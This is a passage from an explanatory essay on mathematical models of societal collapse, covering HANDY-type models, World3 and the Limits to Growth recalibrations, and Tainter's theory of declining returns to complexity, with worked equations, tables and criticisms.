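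In these runs, a larger population lowers nature's capacity $C$ according to $C = 1/(1+fx)$, where $f$ sets how much damage each person does. If nature recovers as the population falls, even after a delay, the upper limit on extraction rises again and people can survive. If the damage is permanent, $C$ stays at the value it had when the population peaked. In the main example, $h$ is 1.9 and $B$ is 1, so a lasting population needs $C$ above 0.9. With $f=0.5$, a peak population above 0.22 pushes $C$ below that level, and permanent damage keeps it there even after the population falls.

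Permanent damage does not always lead to collapse in the 2026 paper's results, although its abstract describes collapse as inevitable. In a run with $h=1$ and $B=0.6$, capacity only needs to stay above 0.4, and Badoual and colleagues find that extinction occurs only when $f$ exceeds about 1.5. The closer a society comes to taking the maximum, the less permanent damage it can survive.

### Pollution and the limits of ingenuity

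*Socio-environmental models with low-dimensional nonlinear ODEs* (Badiale and Cravero, 2026) adds pollution and makes wealth, instead of population, the main driver. Wealth grows by using renewable and non-renewable resources, and pollution grows with wealth. Pollution harms both kinds of resource and raises deaths. Nature removes some pollution, and people can spend wealth to remove more. Population grows only at intermediate levels of wealth per person, which fits modern birth rates better than HANDY's constant 3%.

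They also allow for invention. In *A HANDY-type model with non renewable resources*, Badiale and Cravero had introduced a term for human ingenuity that replenishes non-renewable resources, through new discoveries or substitutes, and they meant it as a compromise between optimists and pessimists. The 2026 version of the term is

$$k\,\frac{w}{w+1}\,z,$$

where $z$ is the non-renewable stock and $w$ is wealth. More wealth speeds up replenishment, but never beyond a rate of $k$.

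Badiale and Cravero prove that wealth in this model cannot keep growing towards infinity. If it did, the rate of resource use, which is proportional to wealth, would eventually exceed the fastest possible regrowth and replenishment. Both resources and the income from them would then shrink towards zero, so wealth would fall. The proof does not rule out ever-larger oscillations, which they note would not be good for a society.

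The model also has "safe harbors", stable equilibria at which population, wealth and natural resources all remain positive. Adding pollution makes these much harder to reach, and they exist only for very particular ranges of parameters. The proof about wealth is sound, but its conclusion follows largely from two assumptions that an optimist would reject, namely that ingenuity has a maximum rate and that each unit of wealth always uses resources at the same rate.

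### Criticisms and replies

The most common objection to these models is that the people in them never change their behaviour. Brander and Taylor's islanders spend 40% of their labour on harvesting whether the forest is full or nearly gone, and nobody owns the trees or limits the felling. Brander and Taylor reply that whether societies reform in time is an empirical question, and they cite the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's finding that some communities do and others don't. They also argue that reform was unlikely on Easter Island, because adults could expect to die at around 30, before a palm they had planted bore fruit, and because even at its fastest the loss of forest was no more than 5% in a lifetime. This is a reasonable defence for one island, but they concede that differences in institutions, rather than in palms, might explain why other Polynesian islands fared better.

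More realistic behaviour need not prevent a collapse. In Pezzey and Anderies's model, the islanders need a minimum amount of food, so they put more labour into harvesting as the forest thins, which makes the overshoot and collapse more extreme. Conservation rules make them less extreme. Taylor later added governance to the island model in his lecture *Environmental crises past present and future*, and Dalton, Coats and Taylor, in *Economics and the Easter Island Metaphor*, discuss how conflict, customs and new technology might worsen or soften the cycle. The HANDY paper lists its constant level of inequality as a limitation and describes plans to let the model determine it. Akhavan and Yorke also accept that their proof may not apply where people can plan their population size and their use of resources.

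HANDY also leaves out technological progress. Motesharrei and colleagues, citing Jevons' paradox, assume that efficient technology encourages enough extra resource use to cancel out what it saves. This is a convenient starting point, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to be exactly equal, and a small difference would add up over the centuries the runs cover.

*Cultural Collapse and System Survival Due to Environmental Modification* (Ackland, Henry and colleagues, 2014) describes a model in which improvements such as irrigation and fertiliser raise the number of people the land can feed, while overcrowding lowers it. A single culture almost never settles at a stable size. It either keeps improving its land faster than its population fills it, or booms and collapses. A faster-breeding rival can also move onto the improving culture's land, overcrowd it and ruin it for both cultures.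 When many cultures compete across a map, each one eventually collapses, but some are always alive and the total population grows.

Another gap is that HANDY and the island model each describe one isolated society, where nobody can import food, emigrate or seize a neighbour's land. Isolation suits Easter Island but not Rome or the Maya cities. Motesharrei and colleagues list trade, several linked regions and wars over resources as future extensions. Ackland and colleagues' simulations suggest that such links could change the models' results, because the whole population can survive even if every culture within it collapses.

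The parameters are also hard to measure. Brander and Taylor call their conversion of a palm's fruiting age into a regrowth rate "plausible but very rough", although that rate determines whether their island booms and crashes. HANDY is even harder to test. Nobody has worked out what an eco-dollar corresponds to in any real society, so nobody can say whether a given country depletes nature at the optimal rate or five times that rate. Motesharrei and colleagues say they intend the model for thought experiments, not for describing actual cases. Badiale and Cravero similarly rule out quantitative predictions from models this small.

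Grammaticos, Willox and Satsuma defend small models because everyone can understand their basic assumptions, unlike those of a complicated black box. HANDY, for example, has only four equations, so a reader can check by hand that nature never quite reaches zero and that commoners in the stable unequal society live on a twelfth of a ration.

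## Why does the Limits to Growth model collapse, and has the world followed it?

World3 has about 150 equations, too many to check by hand. PyWorld3's *The World3 model revisited in Python* gives it 12 state variables, or 29 including those inside the model's delays, while Roman counts 16. But the collapse in its best-known run comes mostly from a few equations for industrial capital, which reduce to a single line.

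### Five sectors, two growth loops and many delays

WorldDynamics, a software version of the model, lists the equations that connect its five sectors:

- **Population** has four age groups. Food, health services, crowding and pollution determine life expectancy, and births depend partly on income.
- **Capital** means factories, machines, schools and hospitals. People consume part of what the factories make. The rest goes to farms, services and new factories.
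- **Agriculture** produces food on a limited area of land. Fertiliser and machinery raise yields, and pollution lowers them.
- **Non-renewable resources** are a single stock of all fuels and minerals, which can only shrink.
- **Pollution** is a single stock of long-lasting pollutants, which nature slowly breaks down.

Two reinforcing loops drive growth, one through births and the other through factories, which make the goods used to build more factories. Hunger, pollution and resource depletion form the main balancing loops, and several of them act late.

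World3 has a lag of about 20 years before pollution does harm, and an equally long lag before changes in income alter how many children people want. It spreads each delay over three stages, so the effect builds up gradually. About a fifth of the pollution released in a given year has begun to do harm after ten years, 58% after 20 years and 94% after 40. If emissions grow by 4% a year, they more than double in 20 years, so the damage visible today reflects less than half of what people are now releasing. The Club of Rome team noted that population can also keep growing for up to 70 years after fertility drops below replacement level, because so many young people have yet to become parents.

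### How extraction crowds out investment

As people use up the richest ores and wells, they need more equipment to extract the same amount from what remains. World3 represents this with one number, $f$, the share of industrial capital that goes to obtaining resources. Only the remaining capital makes goods. If $K$ is industrial capital and $s$ is the share of output that people reinvest in industry, then

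$$\text{output} = \frac{(1-f)K}{3}, \qquad \frac{dK}{dt} = s\times\text{output} - \frac{K}{14},$$

and dividing by $K$ gives

$$\text{growth of capital} = \frac{s(1-f)}{3} - \frac{1}{14}.$$

The 3 means it takes three dollars of capital to make one dollar of goods a year, and the 14 is the average life of a machine in years. Wolfram's *Industrial_Investment*, which documents another version of World3, gives the same two constants and sets consumption at 43% of industrial output. Farms and services get their shares next, and industry gets the rest. When food and services are exactly at the levels people want, farms and services each get 10%, which leaves 37% for industry. The figures below use a round 35% and assume that all capital is in use.

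| Resources left, share of original stock | Capital used for extraction ($f$) | Growth of industrial capital per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | 5% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 10% | 3.4% |
| 40% | 20% | 2.2% |
| 30% | 50% | −1.3% |
| 20% | 70% | −3.6% |

Industrial capital stops growing when $f$, the share of capital used to obtain resources, reaches about 39%, with roughly a third of the resources still in the ground. From then on, machines wear out faster than industry can replace them. Output starts falling even earlier, because as the remaining resources drop from 40% to 30% of the original stock, the share of capital left for making goods drops from 80% to 50%. The same total capital then produces over a third less.

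This can happen quickly. The Club of Rome team assumed that in 1970 the world had 95% of its original resources left, enough for 250 years at that year's rate of use. If use had then grown by 4% a year, the stock would have fallen to 60% of the original in about 2009 and to the level at which growth stops in about 2020. After more than a century as a minor cost, extraction would therefore have become a crippling one in about 12 years. Doubling the original stock would have delayed both dates by only about 16 years.

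Shortages of food or services can also shrink industry, even when resources are plentiful. If food per person falls to half of what people want, farms take 20% of industrial output instead of 10%. If services per person also fall to half of what people want, they take 20% too. That leaves 17% for industry, and capital shrinks by 1.8% a year with $f$ still at 5%.

The decline depends on people continuing to consume 43% of industrial output while their factories wear out. If they cut that share to 33% and reinvested the difference, capital would still grow slightly even with half of it tied up in extraction. Donella Meadows, one of the model's builders, later said that treating investment as whatever output is left over was among the assumptions she found most dubious. Another weakness is that $f$ depends only on how much of the stock remains, so a society that halved its mining would still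 have to tie up the same share of its capital in mines.

### The standard run and the technological fixes

The standard run assumes no major change in how the world works. Population rises from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 3.5 billion in 1970, much as it really did, and industry grows exponentially until extracting resources takes too much of its capital. Farms and hospitals, which by then depend on fertiliser, fuel and equipment, decline with it. Population keeps growing for a while, then falls as deaths rise. In the team's detailed 1974 account of the model, industrial output and food per person both peak in 2015 and population peaks at 7 billion in 2030.

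When the team then doubled the resources, industry grew larger and released more pollution, which ended growth instead. In the 1974 equations, nature breaks pollutants down more slowly as they build up, so the total amount it removes each year can never exceed about 25 times the 1970 amount. If emissions stay above that limit, pollution keeps accumulating. It then kills mainly through hunger. At 30 times the 1970 level, pollution directly shortens life by only 5%, but it destroys half of the land's fertility each year, not counting any recovery.

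The team went on to add one technology after another, most of them starting in 1975:

| Changes to the standard run | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| None | Resource depletion |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, with recycling that cuts their use per unit of output to a quarter | Pollution |
| Both of these, and pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter | Shortage of farmland and food |
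| All of these, and crop yields doubled | Pollution, because industry quadruples |
| Resources, recycling and pollution control as above, and perfect voluntary birth control | Food shortage, a decade or two later |
| All of these technologies together | Soil erosion, resource depletion and pollution, before 2100 |

*The Limits to Growth* concluded that removing one limit lets the system grow until it hits another. This happens because each technological improvement in the model occurs once and by a fixed factor, while population and capital can keep growing exponentially. If pollution per unit of output falls to a quarter and stays there, two doublings of output bring total pollution back to where it started. At 4% growth that takes 35 years. The result would be different if technology kept improving as fast as output grew, and whether it can is the main point of dispute with economists.

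Later researchers base their "comprehensive technology" scenario on the last row. In the version of World3 from the team's 2004 book, cleaner production and higher yields also need extra capital. If they raised the capital needed per dollar of output from $3 to $3.60, for example, the formula above would give capital growth of 2.1% a year instead of 3.9%, even with cheap resources. In this scenario, population levels off, and the decline is milder and comes late in the century.

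### A world that stops growing on purpose

Stopping only one of the two growth loops, population or capital, doesn't prevent collapse in World3. When the team held population constant from 1975, industry grew even faster, exhausted the resources and collapsed. When the team also held capital constant from 1985, the sudden collapse disappeared. But resource use per unit of output was unchanged, so extraction slowly required more of the fixed capital stock and output declined.

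The stabilised world combines limits on population and capital with technology. Births equal deaths from 1975, and from 1990 investment only replaces what wears out. Resource use and pollution per unit of output fall to a quarter of their 1970 levels. People choose more services and fewer goods, farmers protect the soil, and machines last longer. Average income settles at about $1,800 a year, three times the world average in 1970 and half the American average. People have more than twice as much food as in 1970 and live to nearly 70. Resources still run down, but slowly enough to give people time to adapt.

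The model doesn't explain how a society would stabilise its population. The team replaced the equation for births with one that sets them equal to deaths, a change it described as "as mathematically simple as it is socially complicated". It said openly that it was looking for runs in which the world lasts and meets everyone's basic needs. *The Limits to Growth* presents these runs as a choice between futures, and *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) argues that scholars have examined the model's accuracy much more than the values built into that choice.

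### Fifty years of comparisons

Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, compared data for 1970–2000 with the 1972 scenarios and found that the standard run fitted best. Turner also corrected a common belief that the book had predicted collapse before 2000. A 2012 update added another decade of data, reached the same result and linked the decline projected in the standard run to the falling energy return on oil.

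The next test was *Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst, 2020), a Harvard master's thesis by a researcher who now publishes as Gaya Herrington. It compared the 2004 version of World3 with ten kinds of data, including fertility, pollution, industrial output and human welfare. The run with doubled resources and the run with comprehensive technology fitted the data best. The standard run, which she had expected to fit best again, came third, and the stabilised world came last. The journal version, *Update to limits to growth*, followed in 2021.

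One of the two best-fitting scenarios ends in a sharp decline and the other in a moderate one. Branderhorst could not tell which one the world was following, because the scenarios diverge clearly only after 2020 for several variables. She warned that a few more years of data could change or even reverse the ranking.

Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, went further and changed the model to fit the data. They let a computer adjust 35 parameters, one at a time, keeping whichever value brought the model closest to eight data series covering up to 50 years. Their measure of error is the typical gap between model and data, divided by the average of the data. They gave more weight to the series they trusted most, and the total error fell by 18%:

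| Data series | Error of the standard run | Error after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.021 | 0.018 |
| Industrial output | 0.806 | 0.474 |
| Food per person | 1.059 | 1.108 |
| Pollution | 0.675 | 0.337 |
| Non-renewable resources | 0.703 | 0.757 |
| Services per person | 0.929 | 0.619 |
| Human welfare | 0.089 | 0.178 |
| Ecological footprint | 0.462 | 0.343 |
| Weighted total | 0.3318 | 0.2719 |

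The fit improved for industrial output, pollution and services but got worse for food, resources and human welfare, where the error doubled. The rows are also not directly comparable. For population, the model was off by about 2%. For food, the comparison is between yearly growth rates, and an error above one means the model typically missed by more than the average growth rate.

Some of the new parameter values are hard to believe. The share of working-age people in the labour force rises from 75% to 102%. The delay before pollution does harm rises from 20 years to 116. Nebel and colleagues report the largest change for the lifetime of industrial capital, from 2 years to 15.24, but the model's documentation gives the original value as 14 years, which makes the change only about 9%. With a two-year lifetime, half of all capital would wear out each year, and industry could never have grown.

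The recalibrated run still overshoots and collapses because of resource depletion. Nebel and colleagues place the start of the collapse between 2024 and 2030 but don't list exact peak years. Industrial output peaks at about the time of their study, slightly earlier and higher than in the standard run. Food and population also peak higher, but a few years later than in the standard run. Pollution peaks about 50 years later than in the standard run, towards the end of the century.

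Nebel and colleagues read a fall in human welfare after 2019 and a rise in the death rate in 2020 as early signs of a turning point. Both coincided with the Covid-19 pandemic, a kind of event that World3 does not include, and the United Nations' index of human development has since passed its 2019 level. Nebel and colleagues found slower growth in industrial production but no peak. The original dates have already proved wrong in one respect, since the world's population in 2011 passed 7 billion, the peak given in the 1974 account, and reached 8 billion in 2022.

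Warm published another calculation, *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, in January 2026. According to netzero2050's *Limits to Growth Update*, it uses motor vehicle production to measure industrial output and finds slowing growth in physical production, flat production per person and a population approaching its peak. netzero2050 takes this as support for the direction World3 projects. But growth also slows in World3's stabilised world scenario, and vehicle production can level off simply because cars last longer or most households that want one already have one.

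### Why a good fit so far proves little

Most of the constants that represent technology or policy in World3 have two values, one used before a chosen policy year and one used after it. With the policy year set at 1975, runs that differ only in the later values are identical until then. Data from 1900 to 1975 therefore fit a run with new technology exactly as well as the run without it.

Runs that start with different amounts of resources also show the same industrial growth for a long time, because extraction takes 5% of capital until 40% of the stock has gone. In the earlier example with use growing at 4% a year, the original stock and the doubled one would give the same growth until about 2009. Fifty years of good agreement on industrial output could therefore show that the model describes growth well, but we would learn almost nothing from it about what stops growth.

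When Nebel and colleagues started their recalibration from the standard run's resources, the search ended with slightly less than that amount. When they started from twice as much, it ended between the two starting amounts, with a slightly lower total error. The data therefore do not establish the size of the resource stock, although that number largely determines when the collapse comes and whether depletion or pollution causes it.

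The measures for those two causes are also the weakest. Nebel and colleagues use the carbon dioxide concentration in the air to measure pollution, and fossil fuel consumption to measure the use of all non-renewable resources. They acknowledge that neither is a good match and that the timing of the peaks is therefore unreliable.

Pollution in World3 poisons soil and people, but carbon dioxide does little of either. Its concentration also includes a natural background of about 280 parts per million, the level before industrialisation. The total rose from about 326 parts per million in 1970 to 418 in 2022, or by about 0.5% a year, while the part that people added tripled, growing by more than 2% a year. Fitting the model to the growth of the total makes pollution appear to build up very slowly, which may be why the search produced a delay of 116 years. Nebel and colleagues suspect that the choice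 of carbon dioxide shifted their pollution curve.

Fossil fuel consumption leaves out metals and phosphate, and it measures how fast people use resources, not how much is left. Consumption can rise whether the stock is nearly full or nearly empty. Vaclav Smil, a scientist who writes on energy, objected to combining different resources into one stock, because oil is limited but has many substitutes, while phosphate rock has no substitutes but is immensely abundant.

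A more direct test would measure $f$, the share of capital that goes to extraction, because the standard run collapses only if $f$ rises steeply. None of the eight series in the recalibration measures $f$. The energy return on oil, which Turner examined in 2012, comes closer, and Nebel and colleagues report that it has declined steadily. This decline supports the first step of the mechanism for one resource, but not the claim that extraction will take 39% of the world's industrial capital.

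### Nordhaus's attack and the problem of sensitive parameters

In the title of a 1973 paper, the economist William Nordhaus called this style of modelling "measurement without data". Bardi notes in a 2011 book on the debate that the paper was aimed at *World Dynamics*, Forrester's book about World3's predecessor, but applied broadly to *The Limits to Growth* as well. Nordhaus complained that Forrester had not based the model's relationships on data or empirical studies. He also argued that population in the model grew faster as people became richer, whereas birth rates in real countries fall as incomes rise. Finally, he objected that the model lacks technological progress and prices that encourage substitution, and this objection became the core of the economists' case.

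Forrester, Low and Mass (1974), in *The debate on World dynamics*, replied that Nordhaus had tested one relationship in isolation. Data from real countries reflect income, food, crowding and pollution all changing together, so one has to compare them with the whole model's behaviour. The objection about births is weaker against World3, because desired family size in that model falls as industrial output per person rises.

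The complaint about data applies to some parts of World3 more than others. The Club of Rome team based its curve for the effect of food on life expectancy on 1953 figures for individual countries, and supported its curve for resource use with figures on steel and copper. But it admitted that the effect of pollution on human life was almost totally unknown, so the runs that end in a pollution crisis rely on the least certain equations. Donella Meadows later wrote that some of the model's numbers were pure guesses.

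Nordhaus also gave the team some credit, saying in the interview *Debate sobre el crecimiento* that its real contribution was to make explicit and quantitative what people had until then grasped only as an impression. Nordhaus, Stavins and Weitzman (1992) later observed that critics of growth had come to worry less about running out of resources and more about consuming too much.

Uncertainty in a model's numbers matters more if small changes in them alter its results. Vermeulen and de Jongh (1976) found that World3 was sensitive to some of its parameters and that its builders had to tune them (cited in Edmonds and Gershenson, *Modelling Complexity for Policy*, 2013). *Sustainability Risks under Lotka-Volterra Dynamics* (2025) still lists sensitivity to parameters and starting values among the main criticisms of the model.

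Some of this sensitivity arises because capital growth of 3.9% is the difference between two larger numbers, investment of 11.1% and wear of 7.1%. If goods take 10% more capital to make, machines last 10% less long and people consume 10% more of industrial output, which lowers $s$ from 35% to 30.7%, growth falls from 3.9% to 0.9% a year. The same three changes in the opposite direction raise growth to 7.3%. Each change is well within the uncertainty of world statistics. A modeller therefore has to adjust such constants until the model reproduces past growth, and the fit is partly a result of that adjustment.

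Defenders reply that the overall pattern matters more than any one value, and two results support this. When World3 is run many times with random errors in its inputs, the population figures have a standard deviation of 43% of the average, but the general trends persist. The recalibrations by Nebel and colleagues also all end in overshoot and collapse. However, all these runs use the same equations, including the fixed consumption share and the steep rise in $f$, so they cannot show whether those equations are right.

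The Club of Rome team replied that none of its runs is a prediction, and that the model is valid only up to the point where growth ends, because people would change their behaviour once population and income began to fall. Nebel and colleagues agree that one should not draw conclusions from the curves after the peak. The team's reply is a fair answer to critics who pick one run and complain about its dates. But it also weakens the use of later data as evidence that collapse is near, since data cannot confirm a run that was not a prediction. Edmonds and Gershenson warn against using a model built to explore an idea as though it could forecast. The science writer Brian Hayes went through World3's 150 equations and reported that doing so had not raised his confidence in its predictions, though he added that there are few better tools for the job (Hayes 2012).

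## Can a society collapse because its complexity costs too much?

In World3, extraction takes up a growing share of the world's capital because miners dig the richest ores first. Joseph Tainter's *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) applies similar reasoning to problem-solving in general. On this theory, a society can weaken itself without exhausting any natural resource. It eventually loses complexity, meaning its distinct roles, institutions and controls.

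Naked Capitalism's *Is a Tainter Style Collapse in Our Future* (2011) lists the four propositions behind the argument. Societies are organisations for solving problems, they need energy to maintain themselves, added complexity raises the cost per person, and investment in complexity often reaches a point of declining marginal returns. (The marginal return is the extra benefit from one more unit of spending.)

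Tainter (2006), in *Social complexity and sustainability*, explains why returns on complexity decline. People usually respond to a problem by adding something, such as a new office, a specialist, a technology or a rule. This often works, but maintaining the addition takes labour, money or energy. People also choose the effective solutions that need the fewest resources first, so later problems take more resources to solve. In Tainter's account, people add complexity because their problems push them into it, not because they have energy to spare. They would rather avoid the burden, and they often look for the energy to support it afterwards.

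*Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (2025) points out that declining returns do not cause a collapse on their own. They make a society vulnerable in two ways. First, the society uses up its spare problem-solving capacity. Tainter (2014) says in *Complexity, problem-solving, sustainability and resilience* that it needs this capacity for major challenges such as an invasion. Second, taxpayers get less and less for their money, so a province may do better by breaking away. Econlib (2010) quotes Tainter's conclusion that in this situation "collapse may be the most appropriate response".

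### The benefit curve in numbers

Suppose a kingdom adds layers of administration, each using 12 units of grain a year. The benefits below are invented, but they rise, flatten and fall like Tainter's curve.

| Layers | Total benefit | Extra benefit from the last layer | Total cost | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | 50 | 30 | 24 | 26 |
| 3 | 75 | 25 | 36 | 39 |
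| 4 | 90 | 15 | 48 | 42 |
| 5 | 98 | 8 | 60 | 38 |
| 6 | 100 | 2 | 72 | 28 |
| 7 | 94 | −6 | 84 | 10 |
| 8 | 75 | −19 | 96 | −21 |

The marginal return starts to fall at the third layer, but the kingdom is still better off adding a fourth. The fifth layer brings in 8 units and costs 12, so each layer from there on makes the kingdom poorer, even though the total benefit keeps rising until the sixth. The marginal return turns negative at the seventh layer. With eight layers, the administration costs more than the 75 units of benefit it provides, which is the same benefit the kingdom once got from three. Going back to three would save 60 units a year without reducing the benefit, which is why simplifying can be attractive.

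Tainter argues that a kingdom would go past the fourth layer because each step looks affordable and solves an urgent problem, while the damage comes from the total. Governments can also put off the cost. In AD 64, the emperor Nero had to pay for a war with Parthia and for rebuilding Rome after the Great Fire, so he cut the silver in the denarius, the main silver coin, from 98% to 93%. Later emperors kept cutting, and within two centuries the currency was worthless. The coins are good evidence that the government could not pay its bills, but they don't measure what each additional soldier or official achieved.

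### Have returns really declined?

Tainter's figures for American health care come closer to measuring returns. He divides life expectancy by the share of national income spent on health, and finds that this ratio fell by nearly 60% between 1930 and 1982. He explains that doctors first dealt with the diseases that were cheap to cure. The basic research behind penicillin cost no more than $20,000, but curing the remaining diseases costs more and adds less to the average lifespan.

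However, the index exaggerates the decline. Life expectancy rose from about 60 to about 75 years over the period while the share of income spent on health roughly tripled, so Americans would have had to live to about 180 to keep the index level. The index also measures average rather than marginal return. A marginal return would compare the extra years of life with the extra spending, and would have to separate the effect of medicine from that of better food and sanitation.

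A Soviet study from 1924, which Tainter also cites, does measure marginal returns. The first two years of schooling raised a worker's skills by an average of 14.5% a year, the third by 8%, and the fourth to sixth by 4–5% a year. More recently, according to Utah State University, Tainter and colleagues examined three million patents and found that research teams had grown since the mid-1970s while patents per inventor had dropped sharply. Tainter accepts that patents are a controversial measure of research output.

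These cases are evidence of declining returns within particular activities. Declining returns for a whole society are harder to establish, because a society can move its effort from an old activity to a new one. Tainter himself gives the example of steam engines, which pumped water out of coal mines. This made coal cheaper, which made it worthwhile to build more steam engines.

### A society that appoints too many administrators

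Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2021), in *A dynamic network model of societal complexity and resilience*, turned Tainter's argument into a simulation without any resource depletion. Their society has 400 members, each representing something like a family line, with random social ties between them. They all start as labourers. An administrator produces nothing but makes the labourers he is tied to more productive. With $L$ labourers who have no such tie and $C$ who have one, the society produces

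$$E = R\,(L + C^{\phi}),$$

where $\phi$ is 1.05 in the main example. $R$ is a random number between zero and one that is usually close to one, and a low value represents a shock such as a bad harvest. Whenever energy per person falls below a fixed need, the society appoints another administrator, choosing the best-connected candidate. Schunck and colleagues use the number of administrators as their measure of complexity.

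The first administrators have many labourers to organise, but later ones mostly supervise people who already have an administrator. Each appointment also removes a labourer. Under the paper's approximate formula, if one in ten possible ties exists, output in a perfect year peaks at 23% above its starting level, with 23 administrators. With about 100 administrators, output is back at its starting level. If each member needs one unit of energy, even a perfect year then no longer meets the society's needs. The society appoints another administrator at every step, and about 300 steps later it has no labourers left.

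This reproduces Tainter's curve from the cost of administrators alone. But the collapse also depends on the rule that the society appoints an administrator at every shortage and never dismisses one. A society that stopped at 23 administrators would stay at the top of the curve. Schunck and colleagues defend the rule by citing Tainter's argument that societies rarely solve problems by simplifying.

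Members of the modelled society can also switch roles at random. If at least one member switches at each step on average, the society usually lasts a very long time. In one such run, though, just over half the members end up as administrators, and energy per person is only about half of what people need. The society survives because a shortage in the model only leads to more administrators being appointed.

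Limiting growth also changes the outcome. Schunck and colleagues mention a model by Guzmán and colleagues in which the food supply limits the size of a warrior class. In that model, collapses fade once societies become complex.

### Does resource depletion give the same curve?

Ugo Bardi of the University of Florence and two co-authors modelled Tainter's theory differently. Bardi, Falsini and Perissi (2019), in *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse*, a paper first released in 2018, describe society as a kind of food chain. Natural resources $R$ feed the economy $E$, the economy feeds the bureaucracy $B$, and everything ends up as pollution $P$. Bureaucracy here includes the army, the court and the priests. Each flow is proportional to both of the stocks it connects, and bureaucracy multiplies production by $1+B$. The paper states these rules in words. As equations, they are

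$$\begin{aligned}
\dot R &= -k_1(1+B)RE\\
\dot E &= k_1(1+B)RE - k_2EP - k_3EB\\
\dot B &= k_3EB - k_4BP\\
\dot P &= k_2EP + k_4BP
\end{aligned}$$

The first term is production, which turns resources into economic capital. The published constants are 0.38 for production, 0.15 for the economy's losses, 0.3 for the creation of bureaucracy and 0.5 for its decay. Solving the equations with these values gives the run below, in arbitrary units.

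| Time | Resources | Economy | Bureaucracy | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.038 |
| 6 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.114 |
| 12 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.027 |
| 18 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.002 |
| 24 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.000 |
| 30 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.000 |

Production peaks just before time 6, the economy at about 12 and the bureaucracy at about 24. A plot of production against the size of the bureaucracy therefore rises steeply and then falls while the bureaucracy keeps growing. When the bureaucracy shrinks, production does not recover, because the resources are gone. Bardi and colleagues call this hysteresis. They see a parallel in modern governments that cut their bureaucracies without regaining their earlier efficiency.

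With other constants, the bureaucracy may disappear before the economy does, which Bardi and colleagues compare to the feudal society that followed the Western Roman Empire. It may also outlast the economy, as they suggest happened in Constantinople after the Eastern Empire had lost most of its territory.

The curve resembles Tainter's, but in this model returns to complexity decline only because resources become scarce. In the equation for the economy, each unit of bureaucracy adds $k_1R$ to the growth rate and subtracts $k_3$. With the published constants, bureaucracy helps growth as long as more than 79% of the resources remain, and hinders it after that. If resources never ran down, more bureaucracy would always speed up growth, apart from its effect on pollution.

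In the paper, Bardi and colleagues also attribute the decline to diminishing returns from exploiting natural resources, and contrast this with Tainter's view that the problem lies in complexity itself. Yet in a popular summary, *Why do Societies Collapse?* (2019), they write that the study "confirms Tainter's ideas". The study reproduces the shape of his curve but supports a rival explanation for it.

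They find similar loops in World3, where they use services to represent complexity, and in data on the Roman army and on fishing. These comparisons cannot settle the question, because such a loop appears whenever one quantity rises and falls and another follows it after a delay, whatever the reason.

### Why decline can be faster than growth

The Seneca effect is Bardi's name for a decline that is faster than the growth before it. He named it after the Roman philosopher who wrote that "increases are of sluggish growth, but the way to ruin is rapid". *Mind Sized World Models* (Bardi, 2013) describes a model with two stocks, resources and an economy. The economy grows by using the resources and loses a fixed share of itself to wear. It can never shrink faster than this rate of wear, and its rise and fall form a roughly symmetrical bell curve.

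The Seneca effect appears when Bardi adds pollution, which grows by draining the economy:

$$\dot R = -k_1RE, \qquad \dot E = k_1RE - k_2EP, \qquad \dot P = k_2EP - k_3P.$$

In the published example, $k_1$ is 0.117, $k_2$ is 0.75 and $k_3$ is 0.0021. The economy and pollution each start at a ten-thousandth of the initial resources. Because pollution starts so small, it stays negligible for most of the boom. It becomes large enough to stop growth only when the economy is near its maximum size, which is also when pollution multiplies fastest. The inflow of resources is shrinking at the same time, so the economy gains less while losing more to pollution. Solving the equations shows that the economy takes about 28 units of time to grow from a tenth of its peak to the peak, but only about 10 to fall back to a tenth. More than a third of the resources are still unused when the fall begins.

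The speed of this fall depends on the questionable assumption that pollution grows in proportion to the amount already present. A real factory emits smoke even if the air is clean. The speed also depends on the model's constants. In the run with bureaucracy above, the economy takes longer to fall than it took to rise.

Bardi reports that the two-stock model fits historical data on gold mining, whaling and oil extraction in some regions. In 2013 nobody had fitted the Seneca version to data, though Bardi cites the catch of Caspian sturgeon as an example of the same lopsided shape.

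### Diminishing returns from cost and from size

Tainter and Garrett use "diminishing returns" to mean different things. Tainter means the benefit people get from each additional unit of effort, which can fall even in a society that isn't growing. Garrett's returns depend only on a society's size, so its percentage growth slows as it gets larger, even if every official's work is worth what he is paid.

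Under Garrett's law, size alone slows growth towards zero but never makes it negative, whereas in Tainter's theory an extra layer of administration can do outright harm, and removing it can leave people better off.

Bardi's models contain neither effect. They make production proportional to the economy multiplied by the resources. Garrett rejects this form partly because it means the economy's size has no effect on its percentage growth. In Bardi's models, growth slows only because resources run down or the drains on the economy increase.

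A slowdown in growth is therefore compatible with all three explanations. Evidence that favours Tainter's over the other two would have to come from a society whose resources held steady while its new institutions achieved less and less. His health care example partly meets this condition, because diseases did not become harder to cure for lack of raw materials.

### Objections

Complexity is hard to measure. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* observes that Tainter uses the word loosely, for things as different as farming, fuel extraction, research and government. Schunck and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the theory, write that there is little evidence on how complexity changes over time. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as the number of administrators or the size of an army, and each could give a different curve.

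Defenders can reply that the theory's breadth is useful. Existential Crunch's *Mapping out collapse research* reports the view that this is the most compact theory of collapse, because it applies to any society without modification. But the breadth also makes the theory hard to disprove. Unless someone measured the costs and benefits of a society's complexity before it collapsed, one can always say that the costs had become too high.

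Another objection is that some societies have simplified without collapsing. Tainter (1996), in *Complexity, problem solving, and sustainable societies*, described only two long-run outcomes for problem-solving systems, growing energy subsidies or collapse. His 2006 paper adds simplification, with the Byzantine Empire as its example. After losing its richest provinces to Arab armies, the empire could no longer pay its troops, even though it had halved their pay in 616 and again in about 659. It gave soldiers land in return for hereditary service, merged civil administration into the military and cut the cost of government. From 840 the empire nearly doubled in size.

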